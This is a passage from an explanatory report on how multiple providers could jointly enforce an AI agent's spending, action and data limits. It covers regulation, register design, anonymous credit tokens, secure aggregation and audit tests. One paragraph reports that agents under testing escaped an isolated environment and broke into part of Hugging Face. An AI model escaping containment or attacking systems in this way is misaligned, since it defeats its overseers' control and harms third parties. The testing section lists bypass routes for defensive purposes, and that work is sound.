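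The Act's logging rule seems closer to what a limit needs, but each log covers only one system. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) explains that Article 12(1) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It is also unclear how many agents will count as high-risk. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would include general-purpose systems unless their providers clearly exclude high-risk uses.

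The voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable models lists ways to make groups of agents safer, such as methods of identifying systems, but doesn't require providers to adopt any of them. In one afternoon, the studio's agent might delegate to other agents and connect to tools outside its original catalogue. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Act's technical standards don't address agents that do either.

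Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already submit under the Act, perhaps in the EU's AI Office. Pooling could help officials understand failures that involve several firms. But it wouldn't produce a spending total, because companies submit safety plans, test results and incident reports, not records of charges. The Office would also struggle to run a payment check, since it reportedly had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

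Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) lists measures that organisations "should consider" when they deploy agents. It recommends restricting each agent's tools and data, giving the agent a unique identity tied to a responsible person or department, and logging what it does. It also recommends that organisations relying on outside firms ask for features such as logs of tool calls, and consider other suppliers if they can't get them.

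In one of IMDA's case studies, a payroll agent can make its monthly bank transfer only up to an amount that the human resources director approves beforehand. That spending cap, like the framework's other controls, works within a single organisation. A studio in Singapore could follow all of the framework's advice and still have no right to a combined record from its providers.

### A possible specification

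Suppose a legislature wanted providers to share a running total, and gave the job of keeping it to a body called the register. The rule would have to settle at least these points:

| Point to settle | Possible rule | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The payment firm for card purchases, the firm that sends the bill for other charges, and the firm that carries out the action if it is free | Two firms report the same purchase |
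| Which events | Reservations, final charges, refunds, and actions or data access that the limit covers | Late fees and free actions go uncounted |
| Under which identifier | A signed reference to the principal and the limit | A new account or key brings a new budget |
| To whom | One register for each limit | Two registers each approve the full amount |
| How fast | Before approval for large charges, and within a minute for small ones | The agent spends faster than the reports arrive |
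| Above what threshold | No minimum, but providers can combine small charges | Many small charges never appear |
| Who must refuse | The firm about to accept the request | Everyone has accurate records of an overspend that nobody stopped |

The first row matters because several firms may record the same purchase. If every firm in the studio's example reported its own record, the register would count the projector and screen twice, once from the merchants and once from the payment firm, and show $1,017 instead of $527.

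A report on spending needs only an amount, a time, the reference to the limit and a unique number for the event. It doesn't need to include the agent's prompts or the name of the product. A report of a final charge or refund would repeat the original event's number so that the register could adjust the total.

Existing logs would need some work to supply these reports. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* describes agents in consumer finance whose logs were good enough for debugging, but not for explaining individual decisions as US lending law requires. To comply, developers had to use the messages between agents, rather than the calls to the model, as their main audit evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that audit systems are usually designed for one application and one transaction, while an agent's work spreads across organisations whose clocks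 may disagree. If a limit resets, the rule would have to specify which clock determines the reset, and the register's is the obvious choice.

An agent could avoid presenting an identifier by using a shop's website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the detection of disguised agents and requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but they acknowledge that agents might produce fake documents. Purchases are easier to check at payment, because the order needs a card whether a person or an agent places it. Card issuers could apply one shared limit to all the cards a business gives its agents, but this would still miss an agent that used the owner's personal card.

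### How much a delay can hide

Suppose N providers each report every T seconds, and each can accept at most r dollars a second from the agent. Just before a report, a provider has accepted up to r × T dollars that the register doesn't know about. If all the providers report at the same moment, then just before that moment:

unseen spending ≤ N × r × T

Consider an agent with a $500 limit that uses five providers, each of which accepts $2 a second and reports once a minute. The agent could spend 5 × $2 × 60 = $600 before the first reports arrive, exceeding its limit.

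| Time between reports | Most that five providers can have unreported |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $10 |
| 10 seconds | $100 |
| 1 minute | $600 |
| 1 hour | $36,000 |
| 1 day | $864,000 |

The agent can also keep spending during the d seconds between when the providers send their reports and when they receive an order to stop, so the overshoot can approach N × r × (T + d). With a three-second delay, that is $630.

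Staggering the reports lowers the maximum unreported spending. If the five providers take turns, with one reporting every 12 seconds, each still reports once a minute. Just before a report is due, the providers last reported 60, 48, 36, 24 and 12 seconds ago, so at most $360 is unreported, compared with $600 if all five report at the same time.

How often providers should report depends on what they sell. If five services can each charge at most one cent a second, reporting every minute leaves at most $3 unreported, which hardly matters. If each can charge $2 a second, they would have to report every 2.5 seconds to keep the unreported total to $25.

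The formula treats spending as a steady flow, which suits model calls better than purchases, since an agent can spend $310 on a projector at once. A better rule would limit the unreported amount directly. For instance, each provider could accept up to $10 in charges before reporting, and any charge that would take its unreported total past $10 would have to wait until the register had reserved the money. Five providers could then have at most $50 unreported, however fast the agent spent.

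The agent could still raise the unreported total by using more providers, because 60 providers with $10 unreported at each could have $600 unreported altogether. To prevent this, the register could set aside $10 of the budget for each provider before that provider accepts anything. This is preallocation with small shares, which the register refills from the remaining budget after each report.

### Small charges

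An exemption for trivial amounts would spare providers some reporting but could defeat the limit. Suppose a provider had to report only when an agent's spending there passed $20. None of the studio's model providers or tool servers charged more than $14, so the register would omit the $37 and show only $490, hiding the studio's $27 overspend. Someone could also stay under the threshold on purpose, as people do with cash deposits.

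Combining small charges in reports is safer than exempting them. If an agent makes 10,000 model calls at $0.004 each, the provider can send four reports of $10. The rule could also exempt small firms from reporting without exempting their sales. Someone who runs a tool server as a hobby could leave the reporting to the payment firm that collects the fees, but the register would then miss free actions on that server.

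### Refusing a request

The firm about to accept a request is the last one that can stop it. This is the payment firm for the screen purchase, the model provider for an expensive model call, and the tool server's operator for the deletion of a client folder.

Firms also need instructions for when the register doesn't respond, as happened with Germany's deposit file. Each provider could keep approving charges until it had used its $10 share, then refuse any more. During an outage, the studio could finish a web search but would have to wait to buy a projector.

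Mistakes in the register could block legitimate purchases. If a merchant reported a $20 cable as $200, the studio would lose $180 of its budget until someone corrected the entry. The principal therefore needs to see the entries and have a quick way to dispute them.

### Whether firms would share without a law

Chan expects private companies to build most of the infrastructure that agents need, including spending limits, because customers prefer agents they can control. This has largely happened. Torii, a software vendor, reports in its blog post *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* that Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business built caps on single runs, while OpenAI and Google built monthly ones. But Chan warns that companies might set the default limits too high.

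A model provider that caps its own bills may attract cautious customers. It has less reason to build a cap that includes its competitors' charges, because it would sometimes have to turn away customers who had already spent their money elsewhere. But a willing principal can use a gateway without its providers' cooperation, so it would be hard to justify a duty on every provider just to enforce the studio's own $500 limit.

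The case for a duty to share records is stronger when the limit protects somebody other than the principal. Suppose the law limited how much of a hazardous chemical one buyer could order in a month. An agent could exceed the limit by splitting the order among five suppliers, and a buyer who wanted to do so would have a reason to keep the suppliers' records separate. Chan and colleagues suggest giving priority to services of this kind, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals.

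Record sharing doesn't help with every harm to third parties. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack. A user's spending limit would have been irrelevant, and agents that break into a system are unlikely to present an identifier for the victim to report.

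Leading AI companies already share some information voluntarily, under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But practitioners in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), who deal with problems such as scams and child safety, wanted real-time sharing across platforms, and one worried that companies were not working collectively. Chan acknowledges that competition may lead firms to share too little, and that the US set up its council of financial regulators only after the 2008 crisis.

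Chan nevertheless concludes that governments should monitor the situation for now and that significant intervention isn't yet warranted. This seems right for limits that users set for themselves, but is less convincing for splitting, because a government that waits for evidence from individual firms may never get any.

A law could also reward sharing instead of requiring it. Chan and colleagues suggest considering compliance with visibility standards when deciding whether users who run their own agents are liable for harm. US regulators can already reduce fines for health-privacy violations in a similar way. Such a reward might persuade careful firms to take part, but someone who splits purchases on purpose would probably stay out.

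### Self-hosted models and foreign providers

When someone runs a model on their own computer, there is no model provider to report its use. This matters little for a spending limit, because running the model costs only electricity and the agent's purchases still go through merchants and payment firms. It matters more for a data limit, because a local model can read any number of files without any outside firm knowing.

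Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could ask large customers to prove they have adopted measures such as identifiers and logs. This could catch someone running thousands of agents in a data centre, but not someone running one agent on a laptop.

A national rule may also fail to cover foreign providers. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU that offer AI models or systems there, but the operator of a foreign tool server may have no role under the Act and may never learn of a European reporting duty. The rule could instead make a domestic firm in the same transaction responsible for reporting. For example, a local payment firm could report the $9 the studio paid to a foreign price database.

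Free actions on the foreign server would still go uncounted. A government could forbid businesses from connecting their agents to unregistered tools, but this would cut them off from much of the web.

### Who gains power

A duty to refuse would give firms a lawful reason to turn agents away, and some would profit from doing so. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models while competing with the developers who depend on them. If one of these companies ran the register, it could see which rival products were growing and delay their approvals.

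Vanderbilt University's *AI Neutrality* (2026) recommends requiring model providers to be neutral when they serve other businesses. Applying neutrality to a shared total would bar model providers and merchants from running the register, and would require a firm that refuses a request to name the limit it relied on.

Users could also lose out if the best tools accepted only agents from approved deployers. Chan and colleagues worry that those deployers might log far too much, or poorly serve people who speak less common languages. They suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk tools, or only from businesses above a certain size.

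*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a stronger protection. Users would normally be entitled to reach services through an agent of their choice, and platforms would have to justify any restriction with concrete or reasonably expected harm. A payment firm could then refuse the studio's order for exceeding the limit, but not for coming from an unfamiliar agent.

### Competition law and personal data

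Competition authorities may object if rivals exchange details of their customers' spending, because companies can use such information to coordinate prices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an exemption from US antitrust law for sharing AI safety information, modeled on a 2015 law's exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The proposed exemption would cover leading AI companies that share information in good faith to reduce risks. An exemption for sharing records of every charge an agent incurs would be much broader and harder to defend.

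Providers may not need to see each other's records. Each could send its charges to a register and learn only whether the next charge fits within the agent's spending limit.

A merchant could work out the studio's remaining budget from yes-or-no answers alone. It could ask whether $250 fits within the budget, then try $125 or $375 depending on the answer, and so on. Nine questions would be enough to find any balance up to $500 to within a dollar, and the merchant could set its price accordingly. To prevent this, the register could answer only when the agent had signed an order for that exact amount.

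An agent's log may count as personal data, so a record-sharing rule may also have to comply with data protection law. European law requires firms to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose, so a duty to report amounts wouldn't justify reporting searches or product names. The US draft bill would also restrict how agent companies share user data, so it might need to state that they can share the data needed to enforce a user's limit.

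Some model providers promise not to log business customers' text, but they could still comply by calculating the cost of each call as it happens and reporting the amount without keeping the text. The register would still hold a list of amounts and times, which can identify a purchase. If the list leaked, a merchant that sold one projector for $310 at 2:14 p.m. could easily find the matching entry and see the studio's other charges.

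## Sharing a total without sharing the activity behind it

A register of an agent's charges can reveal a lot even without product names, because it records which provider sent each report. If a company's agent pays an employment-law service on Monday and a recruitment site on Tuesday, whoever holds the register may guess that the company is about to replace someone, which neither provider could have guessed from its own record.

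Even checking a permission can reveal private information. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025) give an example in *JustAct*, a framework for software agents that work across organisations. A data processor has to show a patient's consent before it uses a file called cancer_patient_55.csv. Anyone who learns of that duty learns something about the patient's health, so they rule out storing such rules on a ledger that every agent copies. A spending counter on a public blockchain has a similar problem, because anyone can read it.

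Yes-or-no answers from a register would hide an agent's activity from providers, but not from whoever runs the register.

### Credentials with a fixed number of uses

Privacy Pass is a standard for tokens that a website can check without learning who holds them. The agent picks a long random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, which signs it without being able to read the number. The agent then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The agent presents both to a website, which checks the signature and confirms that it hasn't seen the number before. Even if the issuer and the website compare records, they can't connect the token to whoever received it.

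Each of these tokens works once. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) calculates that issuing 1,000 of them with the most widely used method takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) instead describes a single credential that an agent can use a fixed number of times. If a search service allows 100 uses, the agent has 100 slots and produces a different tag for each. Reusing a slot repeats its tag, so the service can refuse the second request. The service learns that a valid credential has an unused slot, but not whose credential it is. Creating and checking each use took about 1.5 milliseconds of computing in Cloudflare's tests.

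The service has to enforce the limit itself. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (2026), a companion draft by Yun and colleagues, warns that an agent loses its guarantee of unlinkability if it exceeds the limit.

These credentials don't provide an aggregate limit, because the tags normally depend on the provider's name. An agent with 100 uses can make 100 requests to each of five services, or 500 in total, and the services can't link the requests to one agent. Providers that shared a key, a common label and one list of tags could count uses together. But the count would ignore price, so a one-cent search would use up as much of the limit as a $310 projector.

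The IETF working group stopped developing these credentials on 22 July 2026, after failing to find an attractive version whose uses would remain unlinkable even to someone with a quantum computer. Without that protection, a provider could save today's records and use a quantum computer to trace people later.

### Tokens that hold a balance

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes how an anonymous token can hold an amount instead of a number of uses. Suppose the design studio's agent starts with a $500 token, spends $37 on models and tools, and then tries to buy the $310 projector.

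1. **Issue.** At the start, the agent picks a random serial number and sends it in disguised form. The issuer checks who the studio is and signs a $500 token without seeing the number.
2. **Spend.** The agent now has a token worth $463. It reveals that token's serial number and the $310 price, and proves that the token is genuine and holds enough. It also sends a disguised serial number for its change.
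3. **Check.** The issuer verifies the proof and looks for the serial number in its list of spent tokens. If the number isn't there, the issuer adds it in the same database transaction.
4. **Change.** The issuer signs a new token for the remainder, which is $153, without learning that amount.

If the agent tries to use a copy of the $463 token, the issuer finds its serial number in the list and refuses. The agent also can't buy the $180 screen with the $153 token, because it can't produce the proof.

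The issuer knows who received the original token, but it learns from each payment only that somebody spent a certain amount. If the issuer's records leaked, the projector merchant could recognise its own $310 sale but couldn't use that entry to find the studio's other charges. But network addresses and request timing can still link payments. The merchant also has a delivery address, and the payment firm has the card details, whatever token the agent uses.

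Cloudflare has built a small demonstration with the Model Context Protocol. A tool server issues a token worth three requests, and the agent uses one of them each time it fetches a pizza menu. Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the tokens as a way to rate-limit AI agents' requests. The February 2026 specification is an individual draft, not an agreed standard.

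### Proving that enough is left

The agent has to show that its balance c is at least as large as the payment s, without revealing c. To do this, it writes the remainder in binary, with a fixed number of digits L:

c − s = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2^(L−1) × b_(L−1)

The spender hides each digit of its new balance in a commitment, a sealed value that it can't change later. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, read as a binary number, equal the old balance minus the payment. The issuer can verify both claims without opening the commitments.

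For the projector, the remainder is 463 − 310 = 153, or 128 + 16 + 8 + 1. For the screen, it would be 153 − 180 = −27, but a sum of powers of two can't be negative. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so −27 becomes a huge positive number, but that number needs more than 250 binary digits and the specification allows at most 128.

In Cloudflare's tests, with up to 1,000 credits, the whole exchange took about 4 milliseconds of computing, and the agent's message was just under two kilobytes. The computing is fast enough to refuse a purchase before it goes through, though the network round trip to the issuer may take much longer.

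The issuer still has to deduct the payment at the same time, because a balance check alone reserves nothing.

### Why independent providers need one list of spent tokens

Suppose the projector and screen merchants could each check tokens and give change, but kept separate lists of spent serial numbers. The agent could show the same $463 token to both:

| Merchant | Price | What the merchant finds | Change it gives |
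|---|---|---|---|
| Projector merchant | $310 | A genuine token that isn't on its list | $153 |
| Screen merchant | $180 | A genuine token that isn't on its list | $283 |

The agent would have spent $490 from a $463 token and would still hold $436 in change. The merchants could discover this by comparing their lists, but only after both sales.

Under the current drafts, merchants couldn't safely check tokens themselves, because checking one requires the issuer's private key. That key also creates tokens, so a merchant with it could create its own budgets. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) therefore requires the same entity to run both the issuer and the service that accepts the tokens. Cloudflare is looking at signatures that anyone could check with a public key. Merchants then wouldn't need the private key, but they would still need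 a common list.

To extend the drafts, every merchant could forward the agent's proof to a single issuer. The issuer would in effect run a shared counter without being able to tell whose budget it was reducing, but it would still learn each amount and which merchant asked.

Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes a newer design in which many websites share a checkpoint, called a Moderator. An organisation that already knows the user, such as a VPN company with a paying subscriber, acts as an Anchor and vouches for that user. The Moderator then issues a credential with a hidden allowance, and the user's agent can use the credential at all of these websites. At each visit, the Moderator learns only whether the allowance meets its rule, and can then raise or lower the allowance.

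The design is for limiting abusive traffic, where a rough limit is good enough. A rough limit works less well for spending, because a user with several Anchors can get several credentials. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) gives the total as X × E, where X is what each credential allows and E is the number of endorsements. If three endorsements each gave the studio a $500 allowance, it could spend $1,500.

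Mozilla also notes that the Moderator has to give everyone the same initial allowance, because it can't see which Anchor vouched for whom. It therefore couldn't give the studio $500 and a larger company $50,000. An aggregate spending limit would need an issuer that checked each principal's legal identity and gave it only one token per budget period.

### Lost change, holds and refunds

An agent's old token becomes invalid as soon as the agent spends it. If the reply with the change gets lost after a $310 purchase, the agent can't use the remaining $153. Schlesinger and Katz require the issuer to keep the change available so the agent can request it again, though the issuer may delete it after a period it has announced. The agent must also save its secret numbers before sending the payment, because it can't use the change without them.

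An issuer could also accept the payment and refuse to give change. Schlesinger and Meunier intend this as a way to cut off abusive customers and acknowledge that the customer has no cryptographic remedy. A dishonest issuer could take the studio's remaining budget in the same way.

These failures waste budget but don't cause overspending. Losing the list of spent tokens is more dangerous, because old tokens could then work again until they expired.

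The issuer can hold more than the expected price and return the difference. If delivery might raise the projector's price to $330, the agent spends $330, and the issuer adds $20 to the change if the final price is $310. But the agent gets no change until the price is final, so it can't use the other $133 of its $463 before then. For card purchases that take a day to settle, the studio would need several smaller tokens. Sub-agents working at the same time would also need separate tokens, which is a form of preallocation.

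Returning the projector a week later is harder because the issuer can add credit back only when it gives change. It would have to issue a separate token once the refund arrived.

### Adding up charges in secret

Providers can also add up their charges without showing them to each other. Suppose a model provider has charged the studio $20, a tool server $17 and a payment firm $490. Each splits its charge into three numbers. The first two are random, and the third is chosen so that the three add up to the charge once the thousands are dropped. For example, the model provider splits $20 into 611, 274 and 135, which add up to 1,020. It keeps 611 and sends one of the remaining numbers to each of the other two providers.

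| Charge | Model provider receives | Tool server receives | Payment firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for models | 611 | 274 | 135 |
| $17 for tools | 302 | 950 | 765 |
| $490 for purchases | 148 | 733 | 609 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 61 | 957 | 509 |

Each provider publishes only its total from the bottom row. The three totals add up to 1,527, so the studio has spent $527. A real system would use a number much larger than 1,000 so that spending couldn't wrap around.

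No provider can work out another's charge from the numbers it receives, but the final total can reveal it. If the model provider and tool server collude, they can subtract their combined $37 from $527 and learn that the payment firm handled $490. Recalculating the total after each purchase also reveals the amount of that purchase. For example, a rise from $37 to $347 reveals a $310 purchase.

The providers could instead calculate only whether the next charge fits within $500. That takes more messages, and all three have to be online. They would also have to reserve the money as part of each check. The method hides the amounts but not the customer's relationships with the providers, since each provider has to know which customer's charges to include.

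It also hides mistakes. If the payment firm enters $49 instead of $490, the result is a believable $86, and the others can't see which figure is wrong.

Prio, a system Mozilla has worked on, uses secret calculations of this general kind. In the PACT design, Prio would estimate how much abusive traffic comes from each Anchor's users. These estimates don't have to be ready before a website answers a request. Secure addition would similarly be better suited to checking an agent's spending each month than to approving each purchase.

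### A decision inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the computer's owner can't normally read. The processor signs a statement identifying the program. Providers could check this statement, then send the program their encrypted charges. The program would keep the running total, reserve money for each purchase and approve or reject it, almost as fast as an ordinary shared counter.

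The computer's owner would see when each provider sent a message, but not the amounts. Keeping the amounts hidden depends on the chip's maker and on the program having no leaks, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The owner could also restart the program from an old backup. If the backup showed a total of $37, the $310 spent on the projector would be missing from the total. To prevent this, the system needs a separate record that nobody can roll back.

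The program could run on the studio's own computer, but merchants would then have to require approved hardware. Mozilla opposes such requirements for web access because they let manufacturers decide which devices and software people can use.

*JustAct* offers another way to limit what people learn. An agent justifies each action with policy statements that prove it is permitted, and these can be shared with only those who need them. Later statements can't overturn a valid justification. This works for checking a patient's consent, but a budget check depends on everything else the agent has bought. An agent could present receipts for $37 and leave out the one for the projector. Someone would still have to certify that the total was complete, or a program in trusted hardware could do it.

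### Why random noise doesn't suit a personal limit

The random noise used in differential privacy works well for totals over large groups. Suppose a regulator wants the average spending of 10,000 studios, each of which spends at most $500. With the privacy-loss parameter ε set to 1, a standard method adds noise with an average size of $500 to the sum, which changes the average by about five cents.

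For a single studio, there is nobody to share the noise with. If the true total is d dollars from the limit, the chance that the noise puts it on the wrong side is:

½ × e^(−d/500)

A studio that had spent $527 would appear to be within its $500 limit about 47% of the time, and one that had spent only $200 would appear to be over it about 27% of the time. A safety margin doesn't help. Reducing the chance of missing an overspend to 1% would require a margin of about $1,956, and the system would then refuse almost every purchase from the start. Averaging repeated answers would make the total more accurate, but each answer would add to the privacy loss.

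### How the methods compare

| | Rate-limited credential | Credit token | Secure addition | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About 1.5 ms of computing, plus a check for repeated tags | About 4 ms of computing, plus a trip to the issuer | Several messages, with every provider online | A trip to the machine |
| Collusion | Parties can compare times and network addresses | Parties can compare times and network addresses | All providers but one can work out the last one's charge | An owner who breaks the chip's protection can read everything |
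| Lost token or message | The agent may lose one use | The agent can't use its remaining balance until it recovers the change | The calculation stops | The provider can ask again |
| Refund | The design has no way to return a use | Simple before the issuer gives change, difficult afterwards | The provider enters a lower charge | The program corrects the total |
| Later investigation | The provider has tags without names | The issuer has amounts without names | Each provider still has its own records | The program can keep an encrypted log |

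Credit tokens reveal the least to whoever keeps the total, but they work poorly for charges that settle late. Trusted hardware handles those charges more easily but requires relying on the chip. The studio needs neither if it enforces its limit through its own gateway, because the gateway's records never have to leave the studio.

### Tracing an agent after something goes wrong

Making payments unlinkable also makes them harder to investigate. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for web agents to prove they are welcome without identifying themselves. They acknowledge that their method can't support lists of banned agents or audits of an agent's behaviour.

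An issuer can punish an agent without identifying it, but only while the agent is presenting its token. It can withhold the change, or deduct more credits for suspicious requests so that the balance runs out sooner. If a merchant discovers a fraud a week later, nobody can trace the serial number to a name or to the agent's current token. Cloudflare points out that some attacks are visible only across many requests, and unlinkable requests are hard to connect.

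A principal could choose to reveal its own history. Each payment message contains the disguised serial number of the next token. If the issuer has kept these messages and the studio has kept its secret numbers, the studio can show an auditor an unbroken chain from the $500 token to its current balance. The studio couldn't leave out a payment in the middle, because each token works only once. A principal that didn't want to reveal its history could delete its secret numbers.

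For purchases that could hurt other people, the issuer could deliberately make the tokens traceable. Every credit token carries a context label that the issuer can read, and any change from a payment keeps the same label. A label that everyone shares, such as "December 2026", doesn't distinguish one principal from another, but if each principal has its own label, the issuer can link all of that principal's payments. Schlesinger and Katz warn against individual labels where full unlinkability matters, but a supplier of hazardous chemicals could insist on them. A search service has much less reason to require them and could accept tokens with the shared label.

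## Checking that the limit held and deciding who pays if it did not

Tracing an agent's payments is useful only after someone notices that the total is wrong. The design studio can test its limit before giving the agent real money, and afterwards compare its own ledger with the providers' charges. If the agent still overspends, someone has to bear the loss.

### Listing the routes

The tester should start by listing every way the agent can spend money, take an action or read data. The studio's list might include:

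- model calls through the gateway, and with any API key left in a settings file
- the agent's own card, and other cards saved in a browser or a merchant's account
- bank transfers, prepaid credit and monthly invoices
- new accounts that the agent can open
- sub-agents, and emails asking a colleague to buy something
- files that the agent opens, and files that a tool server opens for it
- free actions, such as deleting a client folder

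For each route, the tester writes down which counter records its use and what could block it. If either answer is missing, the limit doesn't cover that route. People forget routes, so it helps to check the list against recent bank statements, invoices and stored credentials.

The tester then uses up the limit and tries something small on every route, such as a $1 order or a one-page file. Every attempt should fail. If one succeeds, the agent has a way around the limit.

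### Six tests

The remaining tests need test providers, which are programs that imitate merchants, model providers and tool servers. The tester can make them delay, repeat or lose messages. They also keep their own list of what they accepted. The tester should judge the result by that list, because a faulty gateway may display the wrong total.

Each test below starts with $350 of a $500 limit already spent.

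| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | Sends five $100 orders to five merchants at once | One order succeeds, for a total of $450 | Two or more succeed, for at least $550 |
| Duplicate messages | Delivers one $100 order twice, then its receipt twice | One purchase, counted once | Two purchases, or one purchase counted as $200 |
| Lost reply | Has a merchant accept a $100 order but send no reply, then orders something else for $100 | The first $100 stays reserved, and the system refuses the second order | The system releases the $100 after a timeout, and the total reaches $550 |
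| Late charge | Gets approval for $150, then has the merchant charge $165 the next day | The system records $515, reports the overshoot and refuses further orders | The system still shows $500 |
| Counter outage | Disconnects the counter and sends a $100 order | The system refuses, or uses a share that it set aside earlier | The system approves the order without reserving anything |
| Reissued identity | Replaces the agent's credentials and mandate, then orders something for $200 | The system refuses, because only $150 is left | The new identity starts with $500, and the total reaches $550 |

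A system that refused everything would pass most of these tests, so each test should end with an order that fits within the remaining limit. After the lost reply, for example, $50 is still available, so a $50 order should succeed.

The simultaneous test can also pass by luck if the requests arrive one after another, so the tester should repeat it hundreds of times with random delays. It is also worth switching off reservations to confirm that the tests then fail, much as Zhu and Wang did with their protocol.

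The same tests work for other limits. If two sub-agents each try to open a 15,000-byte client file at the same moment under a 20,000-byte limit, only one should succeed.

A real merchant may not behave the way the tester programmed the test providers to behave. For instance, it might ignore the unique key that is supposed to prevent a duplicate order. The studio could repeat the duplicate test with a cheap purchase from each important merchant, and rerun all the tests whenever it adds a provider or a credential.

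### Reconciling three records

Reconciliation means comparing the principal's ledger, the providers' receipts and the payment records, and explaining every difference. Suppose the studio gives its agent another $500, this time to furnish a reception area, and the agent pays for everything by card:

| Purchase | Studio's ledger | Receipts | Card record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | $220 paid | $220 | $220 |
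| Lamp | $60 paid | $60 and $60 | $60 |
| Chair | $130 reserved, outcome unknown | None | $130 |
| Van hire | $70 paid | $70 | $70, then $25 for fuel four days later |
| Total | $480 | $410 | $505 |

The desk matches in all three records. The other purchases each need an explanation:

1. **The duplicate.** The lamp has two receipts with the same payment number, but the card record has one charge. The studio counts $60 once. If the card record had two charges, the merchant would owe the studio a refund.
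2. **The missing receipt.** The card record confirms that the merchant charged $130 for the chair, so the studio changes its reservation to a payment. It should also ask the merchant for the receipt.
3. **The late charge.** The studio adds $25 for fuel to the $70 it had recorded for the van.

The corrected total is $505, so the agent went $5 over the limit. If the studio had reconciled its records on the day of the van hire, the payments would have totaled $480 and the studio would have concluded that the limit had held. It therefore has to check again after the last date on which a merchant can add a charge.

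The missing receipt would be more worrying if the studio's ledger didn't list the chair either, because that would suggest that the agent had bought it without going through the gateway.

A card record covers only one spending route, so for the meeting room it would have matched the merchants' receipts and still left out the $37 spent on models and tools. Free actions and data access have no payment record. The studio could compare its ledger with the access log of its own file server, but it would have to rely on a tool server's operator to report what that server did with the data.

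### What a signed receipt proves

An AP2 payment receipt lists its issuer, the time, a payment number and whether the payment succeeded. It also contains a hash of the closed mandate, which ties the receipt to one approved payment. The amount is in the mandate, not the receipt, so an auditor needs both.

In a dispute, AP2 requires whoever checks the evidence to verify the mandates, recalculate the hash of the merchant's signed order, and confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If all the checks pass, the studio can prove what the agent ordered, what it approved, and that the payment processor reported success.

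These receipts can't prove that the agent bought nothing else. They have no sequence number and no running total, so if someone removes one, the rest remain valid. In the furniture example, the receipts for the desk, lamp and van would pass every check and add up to $350. The studio could conclude only that:

total spending ≥ $350

Valid receipts alone can never show that total spending stayed within the $500 limit.

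The wallet gets its own copies of receipts, so comparing them with the agent's would reveal one that the agent had lost or hidden. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep receipts or how to retrieve them, and one wallet can't list payments made through another.

If each receipt included the hash of the previous one, a receipt missing from the middle of the chain would be obvious. Someone could still leave out the most recent receipts, and the chain wouldn't include purchases that never produced a receipt.

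### Cedulon

Dogru (2026), in *Cedulon*, proposes an audit layer that checks receipts against a list from the payment firm. A companion draft, IETF's *Cedulon Decision Profile* (2026), describes the main draft's question as whether every settled payment had a receipt behind it. The process is roughly as follows:

1. Before each payment, a separate program checks the request against limits on the amount, the number of payments and cumulative spending. If that program crashes or nobody can reach it, the payment doesn't go ahead.
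2. After the payment, an issuer signs a receipt that contains the payment number and the hash of the previous receipt.
3. At intervals, the issuer signs a checkpoint that gives the number of receipts and their total.
4. An auditor obtains a signed list of payments from the payment firm, covering one account over one period.
5. The auditor matches payments to receipts by payment number, amount and currency. The audit fails if either side has an entry that the other lacks.

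The chair purchase would fail this audit because it has a payment but no receipt. The lamp purchase would also fail because two receipts have the same payment number, even though the studio lost no money. If the card firm listed both van charges under one number, the auditor would have to report $25 as unaccounted for. Dogru allows clocks to disagree by up to five minutes by default, so the studio would need to audit a period that included the fuel charge.

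The auditor must get the payment firm's public key separately from the list, because otherwise a forger could write a false list and sign it with a new key. An auditor without the firm's key can still compare the records but must describe the result as conditional. The issuer could also hide early checkpoints, so Dogru recommends registering them with an outside log.

Dogru notes that a clean audit covers only one account, on one payment system, for one period, and the audit report has to name all three. The audit doesn't cover refunds or partial payments, and it can't detect a payment that the issuer and payment firm both agreed to hide. The auditor also relies on the issuer's word that each purchase met the spending policy.

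If an issuer's computer fails after a payment but before it saves the receipt, the audit can't distinguish the lost receipt from one the issuer deliberately hid. Dogru therefore requires issuers to make sure, before any money moves, that they can save the receipt.

To audit an aggregate limit, the studio would need to get a signed list for every account the agent could use and add up the results, so the audit again depends on the list of routes. The method could work well for a business with a few known accounts if its payment firms agree to sign the lists. The draft is still an individual proposal without IETF consensus, and Dogru published another version on 6 September 2026. A different draft on the IETF site proposes audit records that link what a user intended, what agents were authorised to do and what they did. These records might suit actions better than payments.

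### When every provider obeyed its own limit

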